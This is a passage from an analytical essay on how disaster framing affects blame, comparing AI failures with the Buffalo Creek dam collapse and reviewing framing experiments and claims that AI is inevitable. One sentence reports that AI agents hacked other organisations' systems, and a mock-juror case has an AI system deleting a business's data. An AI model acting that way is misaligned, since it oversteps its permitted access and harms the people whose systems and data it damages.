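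*The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973), the report of the Governor's Ad Hoc Commission of Inquiry, gives the fullest account of who built the dam, drawing on testimony from 91 witnesses. The mine washed its coal, and in the 1950s state officials pressed an earlier owner to stop discharging the dirty water into the creek. The owner considered a filter but asked for a delay in 1959, citing the cost, a depressed market, a steel strike and technical problems. The next year it proposed dams instead, to let the solids settle. The commission thought that a filter would probably have made the dams unnecessary. By the time it reported, the company was installing equipment that would do the same job as a filter.

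Buffalo Mining began building the third dam, the one that failed, in 1968. The only plan was a sketch by a vice-president, who testified, "I wouldn't even begin to be able to engineer a thing like that." The company's workers tipped mine waste from trucks onto a layer of sludge between 40 and 100 feet thick.

The company and state officials had plenty of warning. High water carried away part of the second dam in 1967, after state inspectors had told the company at least four times that this might happen. In 1968 a resident, Pearl Woodrum, complained to the governor. Officials found no record that anyone had approved the dams, as the law required, and informed the county prosecutor. He took no action because he expected to hear from them again if the danger was real. State inspectors gave a rating of "unsatisfactory" in every report from September 1966 to March 1971. When an inspector noted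 the lack of an emergency spillway, the company put in a pipe 24 inches wide.

The inspectors also helped create the hazard. Their job was to keep the creek clean, and in March 1968 the state notified the company that it should, among other things, build the third dam. The inspector responsible was a layman who, according to expert witnesses, could hardly have judged whether such a dam was safe.

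The commission found that Pittston had shown "flagrant disregard" for the safety of the residents. Pittston had sought approval for a different dam in 1964, so it knew the law. The commission also criticised vague statutes, state and federal agencies, the state's society of professional engineers, and universities for training too few specialists. These may all have contributed, but three of the nine commissioners headed state agencies whose conduct the commission was judging, which gave them an interest in spreading the responsibility widely. Some people thought that the residents were also responsible, since any citizen could have gone to court to have an unapproved dam removed. The commission replied that this right was buried so deeply in the statutes that people did not know they had it.

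A federal commission and the citizens' commission also found that Buffalo Mining had blatantly disregarded standard safety practices. None of the three inquiries, then, accepted the "act of God" description. But a grand jury returned no indictments. In 1974 Pittston settled with 645 survivors and relatives of victims for $13.5 million, about $13,000 each after legal fees, so no jury in that case ruled on whether the flood was an act of God. West Virginia had sued for $100 million, and West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *January 14, 1977* records that the governor accepted $1 million. In 1988 the state had to repay the US Army Corps of Engineers $9.5 million for its recovery work.

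The two settlements came to less than a third of the property damage, which the commission put at more than $50 million. As with the AI incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, knowing who was responsible did not guarantee much accountability. But Congress and the state legislature both passed new rules for dams after Buffalo Creek.

Vulnerability also mattered at Buffalo Creek. The mining camps stood on the flood plain because the valley had little other flat land. Telephone lines failed, no emergency agency was effective, and the vice-president misjudged the dam's condition shortly before it broke and ordered no evacuation. The commission believed that better communications might have saved many more lives. Better communications would not have saved the houses, but a filter at the mine would probably have saved both the lives and the houses.

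### Failures of duty

In *Risk and Recreancy* (1993), the sociologist William Freudenburg called this kind of institutional failure "recreancy", which he defined as the failure of institutions to carry out their responsibilities "with the degree of vigor necessary to merit the societal trust they enjoy". The term describes an institution's conduct, not the resulting damage, so a company can be recreant for years before anything breaks. Pittston was recreant when it accepted a half-built dam without a proper engineering analysis, and would have been even if no rain had fallen in February 1972.

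In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (2001), Freudenburg suggests that specialisation may explain both why the risk of death had fallen for a century and why people had still become more worried about risk. Specialists make life safer, but everyone else comes to depend on work they cannot check. Few people on Buffalo Creek could have assessed a dam, just as a bank's customers can't assess a language model. They have to rely on the company and on whoever is supposed to inspect it.

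Recreancy is harder to measure than to define. Kaikkonen (2005), in *The Role of Recreancy in Predicting Risk Perception*, points out that most studies that use the concept to predict how people see risk measure trust instead. Trust is a poor substitute because people can trust a negligent company or distrust a careful one. For example, many of Buffalo Mining's own employees passed the dam every day and raised little alarm.

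Sociologists also argue that disasters people blame on institutions leave longer disputes and deeper distrust than storms or earthquakes do. Ritchie, Gill and Farnham (2013), in *Recreancy Revisited*, studied the town of Cordova, Alaska, after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In material gathered between 2002 and 2010, they found that people still saw institutional failures in both the spill and the clean-up. They associate these failures with a lost sense of security, weaker social ties and a "corrosive community", in which people fall out with one another and with the authorities instead of recovering together.

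Buffalo Creek fits this pattern. In a documentary made 13 years after the flood, a resident, Jack Vernatter, said of the government, "they'll all lie to you, every one of 'em". But he was complaining about what happened after the flood. The authorities had proposed 750 units of public housing but built only 17 model homes and 90 apartments, and they had placed survivors in trailer camps away from their old neighbours. A government could break the same promises after a hurricane, and people would probably distrust it for much the same reasons. Neither Cordova nor Buffalo Creek can be compared with a similar town that suffered an equal loss from a natural hazard, so it's unclear how much of the bitterness came from the human origin of the disaster and how much from the treatment of survivors.

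### Bankers and the turn of events

Many people can create a hazard together without any of them intending it, as happened in the financial crisis of 2008. Competition between AI companies may be closer in this respect to that crisis than to a dam, which has an owner.

On 10 February 2009, four former heads of the British banks RBS and HBOS appeared before the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The transcript, in the committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), begins with apologies. Lord Stevenson, the former chairman of HBOS, was "unreservedly sorry at the turn of events". Sir Fred Goodwin, who had run RBS, said he did not think anyone had foreseen the speed of the collapse.

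Tourish and Hargie (2012), in *Metaphors of failure and the failures of metaphor*, identified four underlying metaphors in the four men's testimony. The bankers presented themselves as followers of the crowd, passive observers, victims who shared in the general pain, and penitents willing to learn. Tourish and Hargie conclude that the main aim seems to have been to reduce the bankers' responsibility in the eyes of the public. None of these roles requires a natural-hazard metaphor such as a tsunami, but the first three have the same effect as one.

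They also argue that the bankers had little success in shaping public debate. The transcript suggests this was partly because the chairman, John McFall, could repeat a question after an evasive answer, which a reader of a press release can't do. McFall read out a dictionary definition of a bank that mentioned the safe keeping of customers' money, and asked whether the banks had lived up to it. Stevenson began to say that his bank "got hit by" something, but McFall interrupted and asked again. After several more evasive answers, Sir Tom McKillop of RBS admitted that "as events have turned out, we required help", and McFall replied, "So it did not live up to it."

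Journalists noticed too. The next morning, *Treasury Select Committee* (Farrell, 2009) reported that the bankers had spent most of the session sharing the blame around and protesting that they were victims of events. According to Rohrer and Vignone, an exchange about earthquakes and hurricanes at a 2010 hearing with American bankers drew so much attention that Reuters put the metaphors in a headline. A striking comparison with nature may be easier to challenge than a dull phrase such as "the turn of events", which can leave people out without a listener noticing.

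Tourish and Hargie worry more that such metaphors can discourage the banks from learning from failure. Someone who believes that a crisis hit his bank has little reason to examine what the bank did. Goodwin's testimony contained a better explanation, one that a regulator could use, though he gave it in defence of the bonus system. RBS had held securities that it considered very safe, but they turned out to be worth 5 or 10 cents in the dollar. The traders had stayed within their limits, but the bank had set those limits using a mistaken estimate of the risk. The study is an interpretation of what four men said at one hearing. It does not measure what the public believed or what the banks later learned, so its conclusions about both are plausible but unproven.

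### Blaming the climate

Floods made worse by climate change fall between earthquakes and dams, because people have altered a natural hazard. Disaster researchers might welcome headlines that blame a flood on climate change, since they at least identify a human cause.

*Stop blaming the climate for disasters* (Raju, Boyd and Otto, 2022) does not dispute that people are changing the climate, but it objects to blaming either nature or the climate for the disasters that follow. Friederike Otto is a pioneer of the research that links particular weather events to climate change, so she is unlikely to play down its effects. Yet AFP described her as adamant that global warming alone cannot explain the rising toll of heatwaves and hurricanes, in an interview that the Oman Observer published as *Don't just blame climate change for weather disasters* (2022).

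Suppose a mayor lets a developer build houses on a flood plain, and ten years later they flood. If the mayor blames climate change, he may be right that it made the rain heavier, and he has named a human cause. But billions of people contributed to climate change, most of them far away, and his explanation leaves out the one decision that the voters could have questioned him about.

The advice to look beyond the hazard is still useful with AI, where people make the hazard. A hospital whose software misreads a scan can blame the company that built the model, perhaps correctly, and say nothing about its own decision to stop having a radiologist check the results. Saying that people made the hazard is better than saying nobody did, but it can still help those who decided whom the hazard would reach avoid accountability.

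### Are any hazards natural?

Kelman and Golding, in *Unnatural hazards*, go further and question whether even the hazards in "natural disasters" are natural. People's decisions about rivers and coasts change the depth and speed of floods. Land use and careless ignition affect wildfires. Even in an earthquake, how much a particular part of a building shakes depends on where and how people built it. People can also set off earthquakes. Pouresmaeil and colleagues cite Oklahoma, where energy development greatly increased seismic activity between 2009 and 2016. If this is right, there is no sharp line between a flood and a dam failure, and an AI system is at the far end of the same range of human influence.

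Kelman and Golding then suggest that the idea of a hazard may be unnecessary. An earthquake can't hurt anyone who isn't vulnerable to it, so without vulnerability it isn't a hazard. They conclude that "The disaster is vulnerability; vulnerability is the disaster."

This doesn't follow, because a disaster needs both a hazard and people vulnerable to it, and needing one doesn't make the other redundant. By the same reasoning, the disaster would be the hazard, since vulnerable people suffer no disaster until something happens to them. The mistake does little harm with earthquakes, where vulnerability is the part people can change. At Buffalo Creek, it would have directed attention to the families who lived below the dam and away from the company that built it.

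Kelman and Golding allow some exceptions, such as gamma-ray bursts and ice ages. They say these are natural disasters in the full sense because people can hardly affect the hazard and the whole planet is vulnerable to it. If an AI system could cause harm on that scale, reducing vulnerability would also achieve almost nothing, but the system's maker could have decided not to build it.

### Four hazards compared

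| | Who makes the hazard? | Who can stop it? | Who is exposed? | Who could have to answer for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Usually nobody | Nobody | People near the fault | Builders, owners and officials, for the state of the buildings |
| Climate-driven flood | Nature, together with emitters all over the world | No one alone, though governments can limit warming and manage rivers | People on low ground and near rivers or coasts | Local authorities and builders, and perhaps large emitters |
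| Dam failure | The owner and its engineers | The owner, or a regulator with the power to give orders | People downstream | The owner, its engineers and the regulator |
| AI failure | The developer, and often the organisation that adapts the system | The developer or the deployer, unless copies are already in other hands | Users, and people about whom others use the system to make decisions | The developer, the deployer and the regulator |

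AI failures most resemble dam failures. In both, the people who can stop the hazard are usually not the ones it would hurt. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility covered who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These are opinions about who should act, and they don't show that anyone can make a developer explain itself. But Saeri and colleagues identify the same incentive problem as at Buffalo Creek, where the mine's owners saved the cost of a filter and the families downstream bore the risk.

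The resemblance has limits. An inspector with a map could have listed every house below the dam, whereas a developer may not know who is using its model, let alone whom they are using it on. A mining company can also drain a reservoir, but a developer can't get back copies of a model it has let people download.

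## Does the wording change whom people blame?

Psychologists test the effect of wording by writing two or more accounts of the same event, giving each reader one at random, and asking who was responsible. If the accounts give the same facts but the groups answer differently, the wording probably made the difference. These experiments suggest that wording can shift blame, but not reliably or for everyone. The better evidence concerns agentless wording about a single accident. The evidence about personified AI is weak, and no experiment found so far tests the effect of describing AI as a tsunami or as inevitable.

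### Dangerous advice from "Dr. A.I."

The experiment closest to the bank chatbot case is about medical advice. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave psychology and linguistics students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I. The model recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one person died.

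In the agent version of the story, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created Dr. A.I. and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on separate scales up to 100. Petersen and Almor expected students who read the agent version to hold the AI more responsible and the company less. They excluded 35 of their 157 students for not finishing or not recalling the story properly, leaving 122.

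| Average responsibility of | Agent version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.07 | 69.29 |
| The AI | 49.89 | 49.14 |
| The patients | 42.82 | 42.09 |

Participants rated the company slightly more responsible in the version that was expected to help it, but the difference is too small to be evidence in either direction. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 points, and with groups this small the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

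Petersen and Almor gave the averages little weight because the ratings clustered at a few values. The most common ratings for the AI were 0, 50 and 100, perhaps because the students disagreed about whether a program can be responsible at all. So they used a statistical model designed for ordered answers, which also took account of each student's experience with AI. In this analysis, students did hold the company less responsible in the agent version (p = 0.036). A result at least this strong would occur about 4 per cent of the time if the wording made no difference. Students with little experience of AI also held the AI more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032), but more experienced students did not.

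The result for the company is fragile. The model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, so its main figure for wording is an estimate for someone with next to no experience of AI, not an average over all the students. This could explain why the model and the averages point in opposite directions. Alternatively, Petersen and Almor may have misread the direction of the effect. They interpret the coefficients as showing more responsibility for the AI in the agent version but less for the company, even though the coefficients have the same signs in both models. If they coded the two versions the same way both times, one of these interpretations is backwards, and the averages suggest it is the one about the company. Only a new analysis of the data could settle this.

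Even if the direction of the effect is right, the experiment tests personification, not natural-hazard framing. Both versions name the company, and both end with families preparing a large lawsuit against it, so no student could have missed that a company was behind the advice. The versions also differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version calls the recommendation an error, and only the instrument version mentions the company's data.

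The firmest finding is that students with more experience of AI held it less responsible. The quarter with the least experience gave it an average of 60 points of responsibility, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. Petersen and Almor think that people who understand AI better don't need to imagine it as a person to make sense of it, and that this makes personified descriptions less likely to sway them. They cite two studies of robots by Kopp and colleagues that fit this idea. Factory workers found a robot more humanlike when it was described as Paul, who waited "patiently" through the lunch break, than when it was described as a UR-5 that was "switched to idle mode". Technology students showed no such effect. But the two studies used somewhat different methods, so the students' expertise may not explain the difference.

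### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nobody can make a chatbot pay compensation, so if people blame one, it matters whom they blame instead once they learn this. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included an AI system deleting a business's data and a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

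Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them gave the same first answer about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, one juror moved its whole share to the deployer. Another divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's to 12 per cent. The third reduced the deployer's share from 40 to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

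Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments, and in 71 of these (73 per cent) they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That count includes jurors who raised everyone else's share in proportion, which is hard to object to because American courts usually do the same with the share of someone who cannot pay. Counting only the judgments in which the victim or user received more than a proportional share gives 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. Some of those jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons, and this can't be ruled out because there was no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing that the AI was excluded.

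One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and none to its maker, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of personification worry about this kind of judgement, but Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, so this juror had read the same description as everyone else. Jurors who credited the AI systems they used in daily life with plans or feelings were barely more likely to blame the AI, and the small correlations (0.12 and 0.11) are compatible with no relationship. People may blame an AI system because it was the last thing to act before the harm, rather than because they think it has a mind.

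Together with the Dr. A.I. experiment, the result suggests how personification could hurt the bank's customer. If the newspaper writes that the chatbot lied, readers may blame the chatbot. When a lawyer then points out that the chatbot can't be blamed, some of the blame may shift to the customer for believing it. Each step is uncertain, and the two experiments used different people and different stories.

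The presence of an AI system can also increase the responsibility assigned to the people working with it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes four studies of this effect. In one, 302 people answered questions about a loan-processing task that led to discrimination. Those who had worked with an AI took 47.81 points of responsibility out of 100, compared with 40.81 for those who had worked with another person. The effect was larger in a study where 602 people judged somebody else. If the bank had kept one employee to watch over its chatbot, that employee might get blame that belongs to the managers who closed the helpline. Nguyen and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for such a position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision.

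Studies of automated driving have produced different results on whether people blame machines more than humans. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members made mistakes, whereas Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. It is therefore risky to infer people's views about compensation from their answers about blame.

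### Mrs Smith and the candle

The clearest evidence about agentless wording comes from a study in which Fausey and Boroditsky told people about a Mrs Smith who started a fire while reaching for a napkin. In one version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Petersen and Almor report that readers of the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more of the cost, and that Tonković and colleagues replicated the finding in 2022.

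The second version still described Mrs Smith reaching across the table, so any reader could work out who had knocked the candle over, but the grammar affected their judgment anyway. A bank that announces that "an error occurred" tells its customers much less about who was responsible, so the wording might protect the bank more than it protected Mrs Smith. However, everyone knows that somebody runs a bank, and customers may distrust a statement from the party with the most to lose, whereas a neutral narrator told the story of the candle.

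In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that people who react differently to two descriptions of the same facts are responding sensibly, because the descriptions carry different information. Speakers tend to say that a candle toppled when they think nobody was much to blame. A reader who sees those words and blames Mrs Smith less has picked up a hint about the speaker's opinion. If this is right, agentless wording works because readers trust the speaker's choice of words, and they might quickly discard the hint once they know who did what.

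Petersen and Almor report that making a harmful thing the subject of a sentence increased the responsibility that readers assigned to radon gas and to obesity, and made educational material about viruses more persuasive. This is helpful in a health campaign, because the gas does the damage and the householder needs to act. The finding suggests that a sentence such as "the wave will wipe out office jobs" could make the wave seem more responsible. But radon has no manufacturer, so the radon result can't show whether such wording also makes a manufacturer seem less responsible.

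Wording may also affect memory. Speakers of some languages mention the agent more often when describing accidents ("she broke the vase"), and these differences predict how well people remember who caused an accident. Inquiries can take years, so it would matter if customers remembered that a bank's chatbot had failed but forgot which company had deployed it. But speakers of different languages differ in other ways, and these studies didn't test memory for companies.

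### "Natural hazard" or "natural disaster"?

Disaster researchers have argued for decades about the phrase "natural disaster" but have run very few experiments on it. Vinnell, Milfont and McClure (2023), in *Natural Hazard Versus Natural Disaster*, ran one in Wellington, New Zealand, a city at high risk of a major earthquake. They recruited people through social media and asked half about preparing for "natural disasters" and the other half about preparing for "natural hazards". The final sample was 603 people, or 604 according to the abstract. About 86 per cent of those who gave their gender were women, so the sample did not represent the city.

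The two groups gave almost the same answers. On a seven-point scale, intentions to prepare averaged 5.29 for natural disasters and 5.20 for natural hazards, a difference that chance could easily explain. People's attitudes and their sense of control were also similar, and the same proportion asked for a guide to preparing for earthquakes. The one difference was that people in the "natural disaster" group agreed slightly more that others like them would approve of their preparing, which counts against the critics of that term.

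Vinnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend "natural hazard". In the group given that term, people with stronger intentions to prepare were more likely to ask for the guide, whereas in the "natural disaster" group the link was not statistically significant. They infer that the word "disaster" makes the damage sound inevitable, so intentions to prepare don't lead to action. But they did not directly test whether the link differed between the groups, and one result can be significant and another not even when the two are similar. Average scores also differed little between the groups, and they had written that a lack of differences would suggest the case against "natural disaster" does not extend to the general public.

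The experiment could not have shown much about blame in any case, because it measured preparation and both groups read a definition containing the words "force of nature". Testing the slogan that no disaster is natural would require removing the word "natural" for half of the readers.

In *Does nature or society create risk*, Jason von Meding and Ksenia Chmutina describe a first study of 507 people in 40 countries. People who thought that disaster risk was natural tended to prefer purely technical protection, and they differed from the others about who or what was to blame. But views about the origin of risk also followed political divisions. Someone's politics could therefore explain both the belief that floods are natural and the preference for a higher sea wall, even if the word "natural" had no effect.

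The researchers also announced a follow-up experiment comparing "disaster" with "natural disaster" in otherwise identical stories. It would supply the evidence missing from the dispute, even if it found no difference, but no published result has turned up.

Changing more than a single word seems to have worked better. Vinnell and colleagues describe experiments published in 2001 and 2007 in which John McClure, a member of their team, and others gave people different explanations of earthquake damage. When the message attributed the damage to causes such as the design of particular buildings, people thought such damage more preventable. Images of widespread destruction made people think it less preventable. The messages about design told people something they may not have known, that one building fell because of its design while others stood. Engineers drew the same lesson from Port-au-Prince.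 People can think damage was preventable without blaming anyone for it, although it is hard to blame an architect for something you think nobody could have prevented.

Attributing a disaster to a human cause does not always make people more willing to act. Chapman and Lickel (2016) gave 211 people an article about a famine caused by severe droughts. For some readers, the article attributed the droughts to climate change. Readers who were sceptical about climate change then found more reasons not to help the victims. These readers did not believe in the human cause that the article named. An article that attributes job losses to the greed of AI companies might have the same effect on readers who admire those companies.

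Calling a disaster natural does not stop its victims from blaming people. *Why are natural disasters not "natural" for victims* (2006) describes an often-observed pattern in which victims focus on whatever human intervention might have prevented the disaster, and frequently blame the agencies that are supposed to help them. The Reverend Crumm's remark about God and the slate truck at Buffalo Creek fits this pattern. People who have lost a house have a strong reason to look past the official description. Wording probably has more influence on the much larger number of people who read about the flood in a newspaper.

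Research on climate change offers a little evidence about the effects of using a metaphor for a vast process, as people do when they call AI a "tsunami". Vinnell and colleagues cite a study in which describing a "war" against climate change, rather than a "race", made the problem seem more urgent and readers more willing to act. In another study, "climate change" led to stronger beliefs and intentions than "global warming", but only among political independents. However, wars and races both involve people, unlike tsunamis, so the first study doesn't show how a metaphor without human actors affects readers.

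People appear to want more done about hazards they see as man-made. In research from 1992 that Vinnell and colleagues cite, people thought technological disasters needed more management than natural ones and were more of a public responsibility. If the word "tsunami" did lead people to see AI as a natural hazard, it could weaken demand for regulation. However, the people in that research were comparing different hazards, such as a nuclear meltdown and a flood, rather than the same hazard described in different words.

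### Putting people back into the description

If leaving people out of a description reduces blame, describing what they did should increase it. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, has run the largest set of experiments on how to talk about AI. The methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) appeared in May 2026, but the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Across three waves, 7,867 American adults took part. Most read one of 32 short messages before answering questions, while a control group answered the questions without reading anything.

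Two of the messages explained that people choose and clean the data, design and adjust the AI system, monitor the results and put them to use. The second added that these people live in a biased society and that their biases affect the results. Readers of the two messages agreed 4.42 and 6.23 per cent less than the control group with statements that AI doesn't need humans. One of the two effects appears to have been only marginally significant.

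These effects are modest, considering how closely the survey questions matched the messages. Readers saw that "AI doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it", then said whether they agreed with statements such as "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI". Those who paid attention for the required 30 seconds had just read the answer. The survey did not include a question about whom they would blame if such a system did harm. A reader can learn that teams of people built a chatbot without concluding that any of them should be held responsible for its advice about mortgages.

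The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The third wave had 14 messages and a control group, with about 225 people per group if the groups were equal, and the researchers measured several kinds of attitude. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. The participants also came from an online panel that rewarded them with air miles for completing surveys. The researchers matched them to the population on age, income, politics and other characteristics, but people who join such a panel may still be unusual in other ways.

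The surveys asked about policy, including whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and several messages accused corporations of putting profits above the public interest. But the quantitative results FrameWorks presents to support its advice cover only what people understood about AI, such as whether it can be biased, and not their support for policies. It is therefore unknown whether messages that describe companies' decisions increased support for regulating those companies.

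One comparison hints that naming who has power matters more than a good metaphor. FrameWorks tested the metaphor of an "echo", in which AI repeats society's biases. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75 per cent with the metaphor alone, which was not significant, and by 6.50 per cent with a version that also described powerful people with a lot of control. That version mentioned only "the powerful", not a developer or a bank.

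In its accompanying recommendations, published in March 2026, the FrameWorks Institute explains why it wants people to be mentioned. Its research found that the public tends to see technology as objective and basically helpful, and that when something goes wrong, people blame whoever misused it rather than the company that built it. This matches the mock jurors who shifted the AI's fault to the user, but not the students who held Health A.I. most responsible. In the students' story, nobody had misused anything. FrameWorks also argues that people find it harder to dismiss harms as "glitches" when they hear about concrete injustices, such as patients being denied care. It bases that claim on its interpretation of how people reason, not on an experiment comparing people who read the word "glitch" with people who didn't.

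### Reassuring is not the same as accurate

FrameWorks also recommends telling people that AI is not aware or conscious in the way humans are. In its focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over" seemed reassured by this. FrameWorks considers this a success because it freed these participants to talk about bias and regulation.

But whether an AI system is conscious has little to do with whether it is dangerous. The dam above Buffalo Creek was not conscious. In 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues note, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into the computer systems of other organisations, and they did not need awareness to do it. FrameWorks held its interviews and focus groups between December 2022 and August 2024, so the participants could not have taken these cases into account. Its preferred definition of AI, a computer process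 for identifying patterns in large amounts of data, also says little about systems that act on what they find. (FrameWorks says that the definition is only a starting point for people who know nothing about AI.)

The FrameWorks Institute warns that people who hear that AI lacks a human mind may conclude that it also lacks human failings, and trust its results too much. The institute therefore advises campaigners who make this point to also mention biased data and human involvement.

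Emphasising human involvement has a similar drawback. Readers can easily take "people are responsible for this system" to mean "people have this system under control". Pittston, for example, was responsible for its dam when it gave way. A message about AI can be right about who should answer for a system and still leave readers too calm about what the system might do. Researchers who test messages should measure both whom readers hold responsible and how dangerous they think the system is, since a message that increases support for regulation by exaggerating how controllable AI is would be no more honest than one that calls AI a tsunami.

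### Accepting the blame

People who describe a harm as nobody's doing may be misjudging their own interests. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) used survey experiments about invented and real crises to compare elected executives, such as mayors and governors, who accepted responsibility with those who shifted it elsewhere. Those who accepted it kept more public support, partly because people saw them as better leaders.

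Accepting blame may not help a company as it can help a politician. A mayor who says "I am responsible" risks losing votes, but if a bank says the same in writing, a customer's lawyer may be able to use it as evidence. The bank might therefore prefer "an error occurred", even if it knew that customers would dislike the phrase. Accepting blame also isn't the same as being accountable. If an apology makes voters think better of a mayor, they may be less inclined to ask for an inquiry. A chief executive who takes full responsibility for a harmful chatbot, but then answers no questions about it, could end up more popular and no more accountable than one who blames a glitch.

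### Testing a tsunami

*Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a guide for campaigners published by the FrameWorks Institute in August 2026, advises against leading with stories of AI as an "unstoppable force beyond human control" and against presenting AI's harms as inevitable. The surveys cannot support this advice, though it may well be good, because none of the 32 messages in them used either kind of language.

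A direct test would need two experiments, because people use different words for particular failures and for the progress of AI in general. The first could use the story of the bank's chatbot. Four groups would each read a different version, in which the bank had put an unreliable chatbot in charge of mortgage advice, an error had occurred, the chatbot had lied, or a perfect storm of technical problems had hit the service. Half of each group would also read that the bank had closed its telephone helpline to save money. If the wording changed whom people blamed only among readers who weren't told this, the remedy would be better reporting of the facts. If it also changed whom the other readers blamed, the choice of words would matter even when the facts were reported.

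The experiment should ask who should have to explain what happened, as well as who was to blame and who should pay. The studies described above mostly measured blame, fault or general responsibility, which are different from accountability. Readers should both rate each party separately and divide 100 per cent between them. Otherwise, an increase in blame for the chatbot might be mistaken for a decrease in blame for the bank when readers had blamed everyone more.

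The second experiment would be about job losses. One group would read that an AI tsunami is about to hit the labour market, another that the change is inevitable, and a third that companies are building and selling systems to replace office workers. A fourth group should read a plain statement that AI will affect a great many jobs very soon, so that researchers can tell whether readers are reacting to the comparison with nature or just to the size and speed of the threat. A fifth group could read about a tsunami that AI companies are making, which would show whether mentioning the companies is enough to cancel any effect of the metaphor.

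The questions in this experiment should separate policies that help people cope from policies that restrain the companies. The Irish Times columnist's argument implies that readers of the tsunami version will support retraining and compensation but see less point in limits on what companies may build. Asking only whether "something should be done" would miss this difference. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), an experiment that varied whether an imaginary assistant was autonomous, measured support for banning advanced AI, and a researcher could use that measure alongside questions about retraining. Asking again a few weeks later would also help, since people hear the tsunami comparison once in an interview but vote much later.

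The experiment would need about 400 readers per version to have a good chance of detecting a small difference between any two versions. That is more than three times the number of people in Petersen and Almor's whole study, but the total for five versions, about 2,000, is still far fewer than FrameWorks surveyed.

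## Is AI development inevitable?

People who call AI development inevitable may mean that it will advance whatever anyone does, that no single company or country can stop it, or that it will advance unless governments act together. AI development would be like the weather only if the first claim were true. One fishing crew can't save an overfished bay by staying in harbour, because the other crews will catch the fish. But the crews could agree on a quota, so the fish aren't disappearing by a law of nature.

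These claims also differ in who can still be asked to explain their choices. If nothing anyone does could affect AI's progress, there is little point in asking a developer why it built a model. If the claim is only that a developer can't stop its rivals, people can still ask how it builds its own models and whether it supports rules that would bind everyone. If progress will continue unless governments act together, ministers should have to explain why they haven't. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it proved another.

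### A stream running downhill

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has published an unusually thorough argument that AI development is inevitable. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" that will eventually reach the bottom, whatever barriers people put in its way.

The argument that AI development is inevitable starts from the claim that past discoveries limit what people can invent next. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, someone usually makes the invention soon after. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones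 on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also found similar solutions. When Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and the concept of zero, as the Spanish did.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that bans fail against any technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Americans could nearly give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. AI that does whole jobs would have no good substitute either. Tools that help cleaners, for example, still require a cleaner in every room, while factories could keep making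 robots to clean more rooms.

The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor could have prevented the telephone. If Bell had given up, Gray would probably have had the patent. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so the case doesn't show whether governments can prevent an invention. For that, Barnett and colleagues have to rely on the failed bans, which they chose as examples themselves.

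They also concede more than their title suggests, accepting that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology of this kind and denying only that people can forgo it entirely. They don't find human cloning a convincing counterexample, partly because it has been feasible for only about one generation. But a generation is most of a working life. If lawmakers delayed full automation for thirty years, they would help a clerk who wanted to keep her job, even if full automation came after she retired.

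The essay ends with a job advertisement that reads, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Mechanize evidently thinks that its own work affects when full automation arrives, so people can ask it to justify the hurry. It answers that automation will bring cures and abundance. Even Keller, a self-described "technodeterminist" (someone who thinks that technology largely determines what a society is like), complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that this part of the argument gets a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence.

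### What Amodei thinks is impossible

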